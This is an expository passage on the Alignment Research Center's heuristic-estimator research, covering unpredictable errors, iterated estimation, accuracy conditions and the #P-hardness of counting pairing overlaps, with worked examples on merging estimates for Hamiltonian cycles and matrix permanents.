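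A better-informed estimate can also be further from the truth. For example, the polynomial z⁶ − 15z² has an average of 0, and mean propagation gives exactly 0 because its errors cancel. Covariance propagation estimates z⁶ as 7 and z² as 1, which gives 7 − 15 = −8. It fully corrects the estimate for z² but only partly corrects the one for z⁶.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu say that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that tracking higher cumulants kept improving the results. But their 2022 paper reports no experiments, and they concede that it is hard to justify formally even the claim that these estimates are better than nothing. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues later adapted the method to random neural networks and tested it in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently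 than sampling* (2026). *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's post about that work, calls the new algorithm a form of cumulant propagation but says several new details were essential to making its error small.

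## An estimator should not predict its own errors

Even an ideal reasoner's revisions sometimes move an estimate further from the truth, so Christiano and colleagues (2024) require only that the estimator could not have predicted the error. They call this the *principle of unpredictable errors*.

The principle comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which a person assigns probabilities and updates them as information arrives. Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, a summary of the 2024 paper, gives the example of a coin with a random bias. Someone picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability p, and tosses it out of sight. Your probability of heads is ½. If you then learn p, your probability becomes p, which might be 0.2 or 0.9. But the average of the possible values of p is ½, so on average you expect no change. If you expected to raise your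 probability, you would have a reason to raise it now.

Under the *martingale property*, a Bayesian's expected future estimate equals their present one. A rise and a fall need not be equally likely. For example, a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of paying $1 million has an expected value of $1. Its value will almost certainly fall to $0 after the draw, but the small chance of a rise to $1 million balances this.

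### Iterated estimation

Let Y again be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120, and let πₙ be the proof of the digit for √n. The estimate of Y was 90 with no arguments, 90.5 after π₁₀₁, and 78 after all twenty proofs.

Suppose G has only π₁₀₁. Adding π₁₀₂ replaces the 4.5 for √102 with the actual digit d, so the new estimate is 86 + d. The ten possible estimates run from 86 to 95 and average 90.5, which is G's present estimate. Before G receives π₁₀₂, then, its best prediction of its next estimate is its present one.

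The opening estimate of 90 was 12 too high, but this doesn't violate the principle. The sum of twenty random digits has a standard deviation of about 13, and nothing indicated in advance that this sum would be low.

Christiano and colleagues call the general property *iterated estimation*. For every expression Y and all sets of arguments Π and Π′ with Π′ contained in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

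The inner term, G(Y | Π), is a definite number that we could find by running the estimator on the larger set of arguments. The outer G has to estimate this number from the smaller set alone. It should not work through the additional arguments, because combining arguments is difficult and an estimator is meant to use only the ones it receives.

The property also covers arguments that give partial information. A proof that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879 shows that its sixth digit is 5, 6, 7 or 8. This raises the estimate for that digit from 4.5 to 6.5 and the estimate for the sum to 92. A later proof of the exact digit would change the estimate for the sum to 90.5, 91.5, 92.5 or 93.5, which average 92.

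Iterated estimation is modeled on the *law of iterated expectations* in probability theory. The average roll of a fair die is 3.5. If you learn whether the roll is odd or even, your expectation becomes 3 for odd or 4 for even, and the average of these is 3.5. In general, if H stands for some information and H′ for part of it, then E[E[Y | H] | H′] = E[Y | H′].

If an estimator lacked this property, we could use its own outputs to improve its estimates. Suppose that G, given only π₁₀₁, returned 90.5 for Y but 92 for the estimate it would return if also given π₁₀₂. Then we would have reason to raise the estimate to 92 immediately, without reading π₁₀₂.

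### Error orthogonality

An estimator's error can average zero and still be predictable from something else the estimator has calculated. Suppose an estimator receives π₁₀₁ and returns 5 for the sixth digit of √101, but leaves its estimate for the sum at 90. Before anyone calculates the digit, the expected error in the sum is 0, so this is consistent with iterated estimation. But if the digit is d, the sum is on average d − 4.5 above 90. Adding d − 4.5 to the estimate would lower its average squared error from 165 to 156.75, if we treat the digits as random and independent.

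*Error orthogonality* rules this out. For all expressions X and Y, and all sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The second is an estimate of any other quantity X, made using only arguments from Π. The outer G must estimate their product as 0, so the estimate of X does not help predict the error.

In the example, let X be the digit d, let Π and Π₁ both contain just π₁₀₁, and let Π₂ be empty. If G uses π₁₀₁ properly, its error is the sum of the other nineteen digits minus 85.5. The best guess for that error is 0 whatever d is, so the product is also 0. For the estimator whose estimate stayed at 90, the product is 8.25, the variance of a random digit.

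The property applies only when Π contains both smaller sets. If Π did not include π₁₀₁, it would be unreasonable to object that π₁₀₁ predicts the error. For instance, if Π and Π₁ are empty and Π₂ contains π₁₀₁, the outer G should return 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25.

The corresponding law for random variables is

E[(Y − E[Y | H]) × E[X | H] | H′] = 0,

which Christiano and colleagues call the *projection law*. The name comes from a geometric picture that TU Berlin's *The Orthogonality Principle* describes. Random variables are points in a space where the distance between two of them is their root-mean-square difference, and "perpendicular" means "uncorrelated". The quantities that we can calculate from the observed data form something like a plane, and the best estimate of Y is the point in the plane nearest to Y. The line from that point to Y is perpendicular to the plane. If it weren't, a step within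 the plane would bring us closer to Y, which means that we could improve the estimate using data we already had.

Setting X = 1 turns the projection law into the law of iterated expectations. The same step does not quite work for heuristic estimators, because the second factor becomes G(1 | Π₁), which is the output of a program and not a written-out 1. Linearity and correct constants don't allow us to replace that output with 1 inside the outer G.

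### Estimates of its own output

Iterated estimation and error orthogonality both involve G's estimates of its own output, and Christiano and colleagues see two difficulties with this.

A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special case. Given the arguments Π′ and an expression of the form G(Y | Π), the program could check whether Π contains Π′ and, if so, return G(Y | Π′). This would not make any other estimate more reasonable.

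Christiano and colleagues compare this to a proof checker that receives the statement "if this checker accepts proof π of x, then x is true". The statement always has a proof. If the checker accepts π, then π proves x, which makes the statement true. If the checker rejects π, a record of its run shows that the condition is false. A good checker should accept this proof by verifying its steps, as it would for any other proof, not because someone programmed it to recognise statements of this form. Similarly, iterated estimation should follow from the estimator's general behaviour. It is an open question whether every linear estimator that respects proofs could be patched to satisfy the two properties.

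The other difficulty is that these properties are hard to use in the search for an estimator. A property is most useful there when it determines the estimates for simple expressions, as linearity did with the estimate of 90 for the sum. But even the simplest equation that follows from iterated estimation contains the code of G, the program we are trying to find.

The two properties are also easy to satisfy trivially. A program that returned 0 for every expression would have both, although it would get constants wrong. The Alignment Research Center describes them as mainly "soundness" conditions, which require the estimates to be consistent with one another but don't require the estimator to make good use of the arguments it receives.

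### Accuracy over a distribution

The alternative is to replace the outer G with a true average over many expressions. Let D be a probability distribution over expressions Y, let f(Y) be an estimate of Y, and let X be a *predictor*, which is any number that we can calculate from the expression. The estimate f is *X-accurate* over D if

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0.

If X is the constant 1, the errors average zero, and f is *1-accurate*. If X is f itself, the error is uncorrelated with the estimate, and f is *self-accurate*. An estimate that is accurate for several predictors is multiaccurate, the same condition as in the earlier example of predicting loan defaults.

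For instance, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. We can calculate Y exactly, but the example still shows how the conditions differ.

| Estimate f | 1-accurate | Self-accurate | c₁-accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3c₂ | yes | yes | no |
| 2c₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| 2c₁ + 6c₂ | yes | no | yes |
| 3c₂ + 1 | no | no | no |

Each "no" in the table corresponds to a way to improve the estimate. The error of 3c₂ is 2c₁, so adding 2c₁ makes it exact. The estimate 2c₁ + 6c₂ varies too much, and multiplying it by 0.55 lowers its average squared error from 9 to 0.9. Subtracting 1 from 3c₂ + 1 makes its average error zero. In general, f is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X cannot reduce its average squared error.

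We can now apply these conditions to a heuristic estimator by using G(Y | Π) as the estimate f(Y):

- 1-accuracy corresponds to iterated estimation. It requires E[Y − G(Y | Π)] = 0.
- Self-accuracy corresponds to error orthogonality. It requires E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(Y | Π′)] = 0 whenever Π contains Π′, so that no estimate from fewer arguments predicts the error of an estimate from more.
- X-accuracy is the general condition, for a predictor that we choose ourselves. It corresponds to error orthogonality for a separate quantity X.

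Because Y now varies, an argument has to be a program that G runs on whichever Y it receives, rather than a fixed calculation such as the proof about √101. G is X-accurate if some set of these programs makes its estimates X-accurate, and the estimates stay X-accurate when we add any further arguments. The programs must also run in time comparable to that needed to calculate X, since otherwise they could simply compute Y.

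Accuracy therefore tests whether an estimator can use the information in X and combine it with other information. Linear regression seems to provide a way to do this. It finds the weighted sum of the predictors with the smallest average squared error, which makes the sum self-accurate and accurate for every predictor. But finding the weights requires the average over D of the product of each pair of predictors.

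### The expected product of normal variables

Christiano and colleagues tested this approach on a problem that looks simple, estimating E[Z₁Z₂...Zₙ] from the covariances of n jointly normal variables Z₁, ..., Zₙ with mean 0. They chose it because it isolates products, the hard part of estimating the output of an arithmetic circuit.

For jointly normal variables, every cumulant above the second is 0, so only the pairings remain in the partition formula. Writing σ₁₂ for the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂, the answer for four variables is

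E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = σ₁₂σ₃₄ + σ₁₃σ₂₄ + σ₁₄σ₂₃.

For any even n, the answer is a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into pairs, where each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. Leon Isserlis published this result in 1918, and the sum is also called the *hafnian* of the covariance matrix. There are 945 pairings for ten variables and about 3 × 10²³ for forty, so adding the terms one by one soon becomes impractical.

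The predictors are partial sums over some of the pairings. A partial sum can be easy to compute even when it has many terms. For example, if we divide forty variables into ten groups of four and pair variables only within their own group, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pairings, but their sum is a product of ten brackets, each with three terms like those in the formula above. Christiano and colleagues consider all the partial sums that we can build by adding sums over different pairings of the same variables and multiplying sums over separate groups of variables.

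Under the distribution D, each covariance is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are set large enough to make it valid, which doesn't affect the answer. The products for two different pairings are uncorrelated, because at least one covariance appears in only one of them and averages zero. The square of each product averages 1, so the average product of two partial sums is the number of pairings they share.

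A single partial sum is therefore 1-accurate and self-accurate. Its error is the sum of the pairings it leaves out, and these are uncorrelated with the ones it includes. The difficulty arises when we combine two overlapping partial sums.

With four variables, call the three products A, B and C, and suppose one argument gives A + B and another gives A + C. Adding these estimates would count A twice. Regression weights each estimate by 2/3, so the combined estimate is (4A + 2B + 2C)/3. Subtracting this from A + B + C leaves an error of (−A + B + C)/3, which is uncorrelated with both A + B and A + C.

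In general, suppose the two partial sums cover sets S and T of pairings. Let |S| be the number of pairings in S, and |S∩T| the number in both sets. The weights a and b must satisfy

|S| = a|S| + b|S∩T| and |T| = a|S∩T| + b|T|.

We can easily calculate |S| and |T| from how the sums were built. But we also need the overlap to find the weights, and anyone who had the weights could solve these equations for the overlap.

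### Why the overlap is hard to count

Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the overlap is *#P-hard*. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting how many solutions something has, when a fast program can check each proposed solution. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in this class. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. Such a method would also imply P = NP, since counting solutions shows whether there are any.

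The proof translates counting the assignments that satisfy a 3-SAT formula, a known #P-hard problem, into counting an overlap. For each place where a true-or-false variable appears in a clause, we create four normal variables, w₁ to w₄. Pairing w₁ with w₃ and w₂ with w₄ stands for "false", and pairing w₁ with w₄ and w₂ with w₃ stands for "true".

We then define two sets of pairings. S contains the pairings that give each true-or-false variable the same value everywhere it appears, whether or not the clauses are satisfied, so it has one pairing for each possible assignment. T contains the pairings that give each clause one of the seven combinations, out of eight, that satisfy it, whether or not a variable has the same value in different clauses. Both partial sums are easy to compute. A pairing belongs to both sets exactly when it represents a consistent assignment that satisfies every clause,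 so the size of the overlap is the number of solutions.

Take the formula with the two clauses "x or y or z" and "not x or y or z". It has six places and so 24 normal variables, which can be paired in about 316 billion ways. S contains 2³ = 8 of these pairings and T contains 7² = 49. The formula is false only when y and z are both false, so six of the eight assignments satisfy it, and S and T have 6 pairings in common. The equations then give weights of about 0.28 for the first partial sum and 0.97 for the second. We can count the solutions by hand for two clauses, but nobody knows how to compute the weights for a formula with hundreds of variables.

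This result shows that, unless every #P problem is easy, no fast program can find an exactly accurate linear combination for every pair of these partial sums. A fast program might still find an accurate non-linear combination, though Christiano and colleagues conjecture that this is impossible too. They further conjecture that no efficient heuristic estimator can be both accurate for all these partial sums and self-accurate. This is a stronger claim because the arguments given to a heuristic estimator could include advice on how to combine them. But such advice would probably have to cover every pair of arguments, and 100 arguments make 4,950 pairs.

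### Approximate accuracy

An estimate could still be nearly accurate. Christiano and colleagues call f approximately X-accurate, with tolerance ε, if

(E[(Y − f)X])² ≤ ε² E[X²] E[f²].

The best correction we could make by adding a multiple of X therefore has a root-mean-square size of at most ε times that of f. The estimate f must also be approximately self-accurate. Otherwise, an estimate could pass by containing so much random noise that any correction would be small in comparison.

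We can approximate the weights by drawing random pairings from T and checking whether each also belongs to S, both of which are easy. If 12% of the sampled pairings do, the overlap is about 12% of |T|. This works much better than drawing random covariance matrices and averaging the products of the predictors. For a single pairing of forty variables, the squared product averages 1, but its variance is 3²⁰ − 1, or about 3.5 billion. Estimating that average to within 10% would take hundreds of billions of matrices.

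The number of sampled pairings required grows with 1/λ⁴, where λ measures how far the predictors are from being redundant. For two predictors, λ is 1 minus their correlation. If two partial sums of equal size share half their pairings, λ is 0.5 and 1/λ⁴ is 16. If each has 59,049 pairings and they share all but one, 1/λ⁴ is about 10¹⁹. So the method is efficient when the arguments don't overlap too much, but it can fail when they nearly repeat one another. We usually don't know λ in advance.

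Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would probably remove this dependence on λ, but Christiano and colleagues believe the result would not always be self-accurate. They leave open whether any efficient method gives approximate accuracy in every case, and expect that such a method would not be simple.

### Why they rejected accuracy

They concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. Accuracy had already run into difficulties with normal variables, and a second case study, on the permanent of a matrix, suggested that requiring accuracy can rule out natural estimates.

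Perhaps the greatest problem, in the view of Christiano and colleagues, is that the choice of D is arbitrary. In the problem with normal variables, each partial sum is 1-accurate only because the covariances average zero. If we instead draw them independently from a distribution with mean 1, then for four variables the true answer averages 3, while a partial sum with one pairing averages 1. Nothing about a particular covariance matrix determines which distribution we should have in mind. Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimate based on a state of knowledge, without having to imagine a population of similar problems.

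They also considered a property called *pulling out known factors*: if Π contains Π′, then

G(G(X | Π′) × Y | Π) = G(X | Π′) × G(Y | Π).

Under this property, a number that G could already have calculated should behave like a constant. But the property also concerns G's estimates of its own output, so it probably has the same problems as iterated estimation. They still find it plausible that some further property, together with linearity and respect for proofs, would leave only reasonable estimators.

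### Later work

By the time the paper appeared, the Alignment Research Center had largely moved on to another approach, and it later adopted a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that, for any kind of computation, some estimator can use the computation's structure to do at least as well as random sampling. In the time it takes to run the computation on 1/ε² random inputs, the estimator should reach an average squared error no larger than those samples would give.

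Unlike accuracy, this goal limits the size of the error. In the problem with normal variables, always answering 0 is both 1-accurate and self-accurate, however large the true value is. But the new goal still depends on a distribution, because each computation includes a random part and the squared error is averaged over it. Without the random part, the explanation given to the estimator could state the answer.

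Random problems of this kind have proved easier to handle. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, a May 2026 post from the Alignment Research Center, estimates the average over x of products F(c₁, x) × ... × F(cₖ, x), where the c's are random. The method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step. It uses the distribution of the remaining factors to discard the parts of the current product that are likely to matter least once those factors are multiplied in.

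One application of the new method is counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas, where it roughly matches sampling. This is consistent with the hardness proof, which concerns exact counts for the worst formulas, while the method gives approximate counts for typical ones. The method does less well on permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. For matrices of 1s and −1s, matching sampling is trivial because the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated, as the pairings are in the problem with normal variables.

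The Alignment Research Center's newer work still uses the principle of unpredictable errors informally. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, many of the newer estimators add up terms that are "subjectively" uncorrelated, meaning that a clever gambler with limited computing time would see no link between them, just as the gambler would see none between the next election and the trillionth digit of π. Under the same account, an estimator may not assume that unexamined cases resemble the ones it has sampled. The approximate method for combining partial sums seems to break this rule, because it infers the size of an overlap from a random sample of pairings.

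## Combining two arguments about one quantity

The proofs about the digits of √101 to √120 were easy to combine because each one corrected a different term of a sum. Combining is harder when two arguments each give an estimate of the whole quantity. Both arguments may be sound even if one gives 167 and the other 222, and the estimator has to return one number that reflects both. Averaging the estimates doesn't work in general, because if one argument proves that the quantity is 0, the estimator should return 0 whatever the other argument gives.

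An appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* treats merging two arguments about one quantity as a core challenge in building an estimator and works through an example about round trips.

### Round trips through a graph

Suppose a graph has n vertices, with a weighted directed edge from each vertex to every other. A *Hamiltonian cycle* is a round trip that visits every vertex exactly once, and its weight is the product of the weights of its edges. The problem is to estimate the total weight of all (n − 1)! such cycles. Computing the total exactly is infeasible for large graphs, since even deciding whether any cycle has a non-zero weight is NP-hard.

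Suppose we have four vertices, A to D. We give every edge a weight of 2, then triple the weight of each edge that leaves A and halve the weight of each edge that enters B.

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | – | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | – |

Every cycle leaves A once and enters B once, so each of the six cycles has weight 2⁴ × 3 × ½ = 24, and the total is 144. An estimator given only the table cannot use this shortcut.

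The naive estimate presumes that the product of n random edges has nothing to do with whether they form a cycle. If W is the average edge weight, this gives

S₀ = (n − 1)! Wⁿ.

Here W is 31/12 and S₀ is 267, which is too high because four random edges can leave A several times, while a cycle leaves it only once. We can correct for this by picking one random outgoing edge from each vertex. The average weights of the edges leaving A, B, C and D are 5, 2, 5/3 and 5/3, and their product times 3! gives S_out = 167. But this estimate still allows several chosen edges to enter the same vertex. If we instead pick one random incoming edge for each vertex, the averages are 2, 5/3, 10/3 and 10/3, and S_in = 222.

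### Presuming independence once more

To merge the two estimates, suppose for now that all the weights are positive. We draw n edges with replacement, choosing each edge with probability proportional to its weight. The probability of drawing a given set of n different edges is then proportional to the product of their weights. So the total weight of the cycles equals the probability of drawing a cycle times a factor proportional to Wⁿ.

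Let "out" be the event that exactly one of the drawn edges leaves each vertex, and "in" the event that exactly one enters each vertex. Their probabilities are

P(out) = (n!/nⁿ) × S_out/S₀ and P(in) = (n!/nⁿ) × S_in/S₀,

or 5.8% and 7.8% in the example. The edges form a Hamiltonian cycle only if both events happen. Nobody knows a fast way to calculate how often that is, so we presume that the events are independent and multiply their probabilities. Both can also happen when the edges form several short loops, such as A to B to A and C to D to C. We therefore also presume that the chance of getting one long cycle and not several short ones doesn't depend on the weights.

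The estimate is then a constant times S₀ × (S_out/S₀) × (S_in/S₀). The constant follows from a graph whose edges all have the same weight w. There S₀, S_out and S_in all equal the true total, (n − 1)! wⁿ, so a sensible merge must equal it too, and the constant must be 1:

merged estimate = S_in × S_out / S₀.

In the example this gives 139, much closer to 144 than any of the three estimates used to compute it. The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of (n − 1)!, which must be a mistake. With four vertices and all weights equal to 1, there are six cycles of weight 1, so the total should be 6, but the printed formula gives 36.

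Equivalently, each argument multiplies the naive estimate by a correction factor. The outgoing edges give a factor of 0.62 and the incoming edges give 0.83, so the merged estimate is 267 × 0.62 × 0.83. If no edge enters B, the incoming factor is 0, so the merged estimate is correctly 0.

Negative weights need separate treatment, since a probability can't be negative. Christiano, Neyman and Xu estimate the total for cycles with a positive product and the total for cycles with a negative product, then subtract. The result is unreliable when the two totals are nearly equal. If they are 1,000 and 990, an error of 1% in either can roughly double the answer or reduce it to about zero. No fast method could avoid this problem in general, because even finding the sign of the difference is #P-hard.

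### When one edge outweighs the rest

Christiano, Neyman and Xu report, without giving figures, that the merged estimate is better than both S_in and S_out for many kinds of random graph. But when the edge weights follow a power law, where a few edges are far heavier than the others, it can be much worse than even S₀.

Suppose every edge among four vertices has weight 1, except the edge from A to B, which has weight 100. Two of the six cycles use the heavy edge, so the total is 2 × 100 + 4 = 204. S_out and S_in both equal 204 exactly. S₀ is about 43,900, because four random draws with an average weight of 9.25 can include the heavy edge more than once. The merged estimate is 204 × 204/43,900, or about 0.95, which is roughly 200 times too small even though S_out and S_in are both correct.

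The error comes from presuming that "out" and "in" are independent. Each draw picks the heavy edge with probability 90%, so most sequences contain it at least twice. In those sequences, "out" and "in" both fail. The two events are rare for the same reason, so multiplying their probabilities counts that reason twice.

Tao's advanced heuristic suggests a repair, which is to presume independence only among sequences with no repeated edge. If "distinct" is the event that all n edges are different, then

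P(out and in) ≈ P(out) × P(in) / P(distinct).

With equal weights, P(distinct) is already only 57%, so we have to compare against that figure to keep the equal-weights case right. In the heavy-edge graph, P(distinct) is 0.27%. This multiplies the merged estimate by 57/0.27, or about 215, and gives exactly 204. (The paper tells the reader to multiply by P(distinct), but its own derivation divides by it, and multiplying would make 0.95 smaller still.)

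The repaired merge is simpler if we replace S₀ with (n − 1)! times the average product of n *different* edges. That number is also 204 here, so the formula becomes 204 × 204/204.

P(distinct) is quick to calculate exactly. The sum of the products of n different edges is the coefficient of tⁿ in the product of (1 + wt) over all edge weights w, which we can multiply out one edge at a time. Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe the exact calculation as "not easy" and presume independence again instead. An edge with a share p of the total weight comes up at most once with probability (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and they multiply these probabilities over all the edges. In the example this gives a merged estimate of about 168. With this approximation, they found the repaired estimate typically much better than either S_in or S_out.

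### The permanent of a matrix

The 2024 paper on unpredictable errors tries the same kind of merge on a related quantity, the *permanent*. The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of the n! products we get by choosing n entries with one in each row and one in each column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc, which is the determinant without the minus sign. Calculating the permanent exactly is #P-hard even if every entry is 0 or 1. If the entries are edge weights, each product is the weight of a set of edges for which "out" and "in" both happen, so the permanent is the quantity we had to guess for the cycles.

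Christiano and colleagues consider three estimates, which correspond to S_out, S_in and S₀:

- E_row is n!/nⁿ times the product of the row sums. It presumes that the columns chosen in different rows are independent.
- E_col is n!/nⁿ times the product of the column sums.
- E_ms is n! times the nth power of the average entry.

The goal is a merge that is accurate over a distribution D of matrices whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. E_row already does well by this standard. If we know which numbers are in each row but not their order, the average permanent over all possible orders is exactly E_row. So nothing that depends only on the contents of the rows, including E_row itself and E_ms, can predict the error of E_row. The same holds for E_col, with columns in place of rows.

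To merge the estimates, Christiano and colleagues use linear regression. For 3 × 3 matrices, regression on the row and column estimates gives 9/11 × (E_row + E_col). This sum is accurate for both of its parts but no longer for E_ms. Each part already contains everything that E_ms can predict about the permanent, so the sum contains it 18/11 times. Including E_ms as a third predictor removes the excess:

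(41 E_row + 41 E_col − 14 E_ms) / 47.

These weights come from solving the regression equations directly, because the paper's general formula has an error in the first coefficient. The weights are easy to calculate here, unlike those for overlapping sums of pairings, because each average over D has a short formula.

### What goes wrong with regression

For a 3 × 3 matrix with one entry of 10 and eight zeros, E_row and E_col are 0 and E_ms is 8.2, so the regression estimate of the permanent is −2.5. But a one-line proof shows that a matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent, so respect for proofs requires some argument that would keep the estimate at 0 or above.

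Christiano and colleagues know of no natural way to add this requirement and keep the accuracy. They suggest that an artificial way may exist, in which the estimator returns the same constant for every matrix without negative entries and uses some weighted sum for the rest. But they think it would be a mistake to ignore the row and column sums of the matrices without negative entries.

The regression estimate also fails the equal-weights test. For a 3 × 3 matrix of 1s, all three predictors equal 6, the true permanent, but their weighted sum is 8.7. For a 10 × 10 matrix of 1s, the weighted sum is almost twice the true value.

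This absurd-looking result follows from the choice of D. A matrix of 1s is very untypical of D, under which the permanent is as likely to be negative as positive. For n = 10, E_row accounts for only about 0.04% of the variance of the permanent, and E_row and E_col are almost uncorrelated. Each gives a little separate information about a number whose best guess is otherwise 0, so the best policy is to add them at nearly full weight. For a matrix of positive entries, most of each estimate comes from the overall size of the entries, and adding the estimates counts that size twice.

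### Multiplying the corrections instead

The merge used for Hamiltonian cycles carries over to the permanent as E_row × E_col/E_ms. The justification is simplest for a matrix of 0s and 1s. We draw n positions at random and presume that, given that every drawn entry is 1, having one position in each row is independent of having one in each column. No constant needs adjusting, since the permanent doesn't require the positions to form a single cycle.

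If every entry is a positive row factor times a positive column factor, this formula is exact. For row factors 1, 2, 3 and column factors 1, 1, 2, the matrix has rows (1, 1, 2), (2, 2, 4) and (3, 3, 6), and the estimates are:

| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| E_ms | 114 |
| E_row | 85 |
| E_col | 96 |
| Regression over D | 124 |
| E_row × E_col/E_ms | 72 |
| True permanent | 72 |

It also gives 0 for the matrix with a single 10, and it can never be negative when the entries aren't.

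However, the formula isn't accurate. Over the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of 0s and 1s, it averages 0.41, counting 0/0 as 0, while the permanent averages 0.5. Replacing E_ms with the estimate based on n different entries, as in the heavy-edge graph, raises the formula's average to 0.47. Christiano and colleagues find that this change brings the formula closer to self-accuracy but doesn't achieve it, and they know of no natural distribution over which the original formula even has the right mean.

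Over D, the formula can divide by zero. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, −2) has a permanent of −4, but its entries add up to 0, so E_ms is 0. The regression estimate for 2 × 2 matrices, E_row + E_col − E_ms + ½, gives −3.5. If we borrow the device for negative weights and treat positive and negative products separately, multiplying gives 0 − 4 = −4, the exact permanent. But this can't improve accuracy in general, because a matrix of 0s and 1s has no negative products, so its estimate doesn't change.

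Multiplying presumes that the arguments correct a shared starting estimate and that their corrections are independent. It needs a nonzero starting estimate but no population of matrices. Regression needs a population, and its weights are right only on average over it. Adding and multiplying give nearly the same result for two small corrections to a shared estimate. For example, lowering a number by 1% and then by 2% lowers it by 2.98%, while adding the corrections lowers it by 3%. The choice between adding and multiplying matters when a correction is large, when it is a factor of 0, or when positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

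Neither method is linear. The permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix of 1s is provably the sum of the permanents of the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying gives an estimate of 2 for the original matrix and 0.89 for each of the other two, for a total of 1.78. Regression gives 2.5 for the original matrix and a total of 2.75 for the other two. Once it had the proof, a linear estimator that respects proofs would have to give the same value for the original matrix as for the sum.

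No known rule fits both examples. Christiano and colleagues list merging arguments in a reasonable way as an open problem. ARC's later methods for random products build a single estimate step by step, so they don't show how to combine two estimates made separately.

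## Misleading arguments and truths without an argument

Someone has to choose which arguments to supply to the rules for merging estimates of cycles and permanents. For the sum of the digits of √101 to √120, supplying only the proofs for the nine large digits made the estimate far too high, but adding the other eleven proofs would correct it. An appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* gives examples of misleading estimates that good arguments never correct, however many are supplied.

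### Choosing which true arguments to supply

All the examples are sums whose terms look random. Each argument calculates one term, and the estimator adds these terms and counts the others as 0.

Suppose a sum has a million terms, each +0.001 or −0.001. Its standard deviation is 1, so the initial estimate of 0 is usually quite good. Someone who supplies only the positive terms can raise the estimate to about 500, and the estimate returns to near the truth only after somebody calculates a large share of the negative terms.

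With infinitely many terms, the estimate may never settle. Let f(x) be +1 or −1 with equal probability for each x, and let

X = f(1) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + ...

The variances of the terms add up to 3.6, so X is finite with probability 1 and typically within about 2 of 0. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. Someone can therefore raise the estimate to 100 by supplying about the first 150,000 positive terms. An opponent can then lower it to −100 by supplying about 1.2 million negative terms, and the two can continue forever.

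One possible defence is a debate in which two people take turns supplying one argument each, one trying to raise the estimate and the other trying to lower it. This works badly when one side's arguments are stronger. Suppose f(x) is now 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, which still averages 0. Each debater does best by supplying the earliest unused term that helps their side. After 1,000 turns each, the estimate includes every 2 up to about x = 3,000, but the −1s only up to about x = 1,500. The roughly 500 unmatched 2s between those points put the estimate about 6 above the true total, whose standard deviation is 2.7. After a million turns each, the estimate is about 60 too high, and the error keeps growing. Letting the second debater supply two terms per turn would fix this sum, but another sum would need a different ratio.

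Another defence is to consider only quantities with proved bounds. Suppose the terms are ±1 again, and we replace any total below −1 with −1 and any total above 1 with 1, so that the result is provably between −1 and 1. If the supplied terms add up to less than −100, there is less than a 1% chance that the remaining terms make up the difference, so the estimate must be about −0.98 or lower. Further terms can then take the running total above 100 and the estimate above 0.98. The bounds limit the size of the error, but they don't stop the estimate from swinging back and forth forever.

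Christiano, Neyman and Xu conclude that a robust estimate would have to account for how someone selected the arguments. If that person was looking for the argument that raises the estimate most, their failure to find a stronger one is evidence. A heuristic estimator can't use this evidence, because it receives only Y and Π and makes no assumption about where Π came from. They still consider G(Y | Π) a reasonable estimate when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments.

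They also think the problem is limited to badly behaved quantities. If we divide f(x) by x² instead of x^(2/3), then once the estimate includes the first 1,000 terms, the remaining terms can change it by at most 0.001, whichever ones are chosen. But they have no general definition of "well behaved". They concede that if some subtler kind of cherry-picking worked on arbitrary quantities, it would call the whole project into question.

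### Plausibility as a game

Suppose mathematicians checked prime after prime beyond some point and found no more twin primes. We should eventually stop betting on the density calculation. But would there have to be an argument we had overlooked that explains why the twin primes stopped?

To make this question precise, Christiano, Neyman and Xu consider what amounts to a game about a statement φ. Let G(φ | Π) be the estimated probability of φ. A sceptic supplies a set of arguments Π to lower this probability, and a defender then adds more arguments to raise it. The statement is *heuristically plausible* if there is some positive number that the defender can always get above, whatever the sceptic has supplied. In symbols, φ is plausible if

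inf over Π of ( sup over Π′ containing Π of G(φ | Π′) ) > 0,

where "sup" is the highest value the defender can reach or approach, and "inf" is the lowest the sceptic can force that value to be. We can call the left side the *plausibility* of φ. For example, the density calculation lowers the probability that there are only finitely many twin primes to 0. That statement is therefore implausible unless someone can find a reason for x and x + 2 to avoid being prime together.

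The defender must be allowed to reply last because of sums like X. Even if X is positive, a sceptic can make that look almost impossible by presenting enough negative terms. The defender can always reply with positive terms, but no opening argument could make such replies unnecessary.

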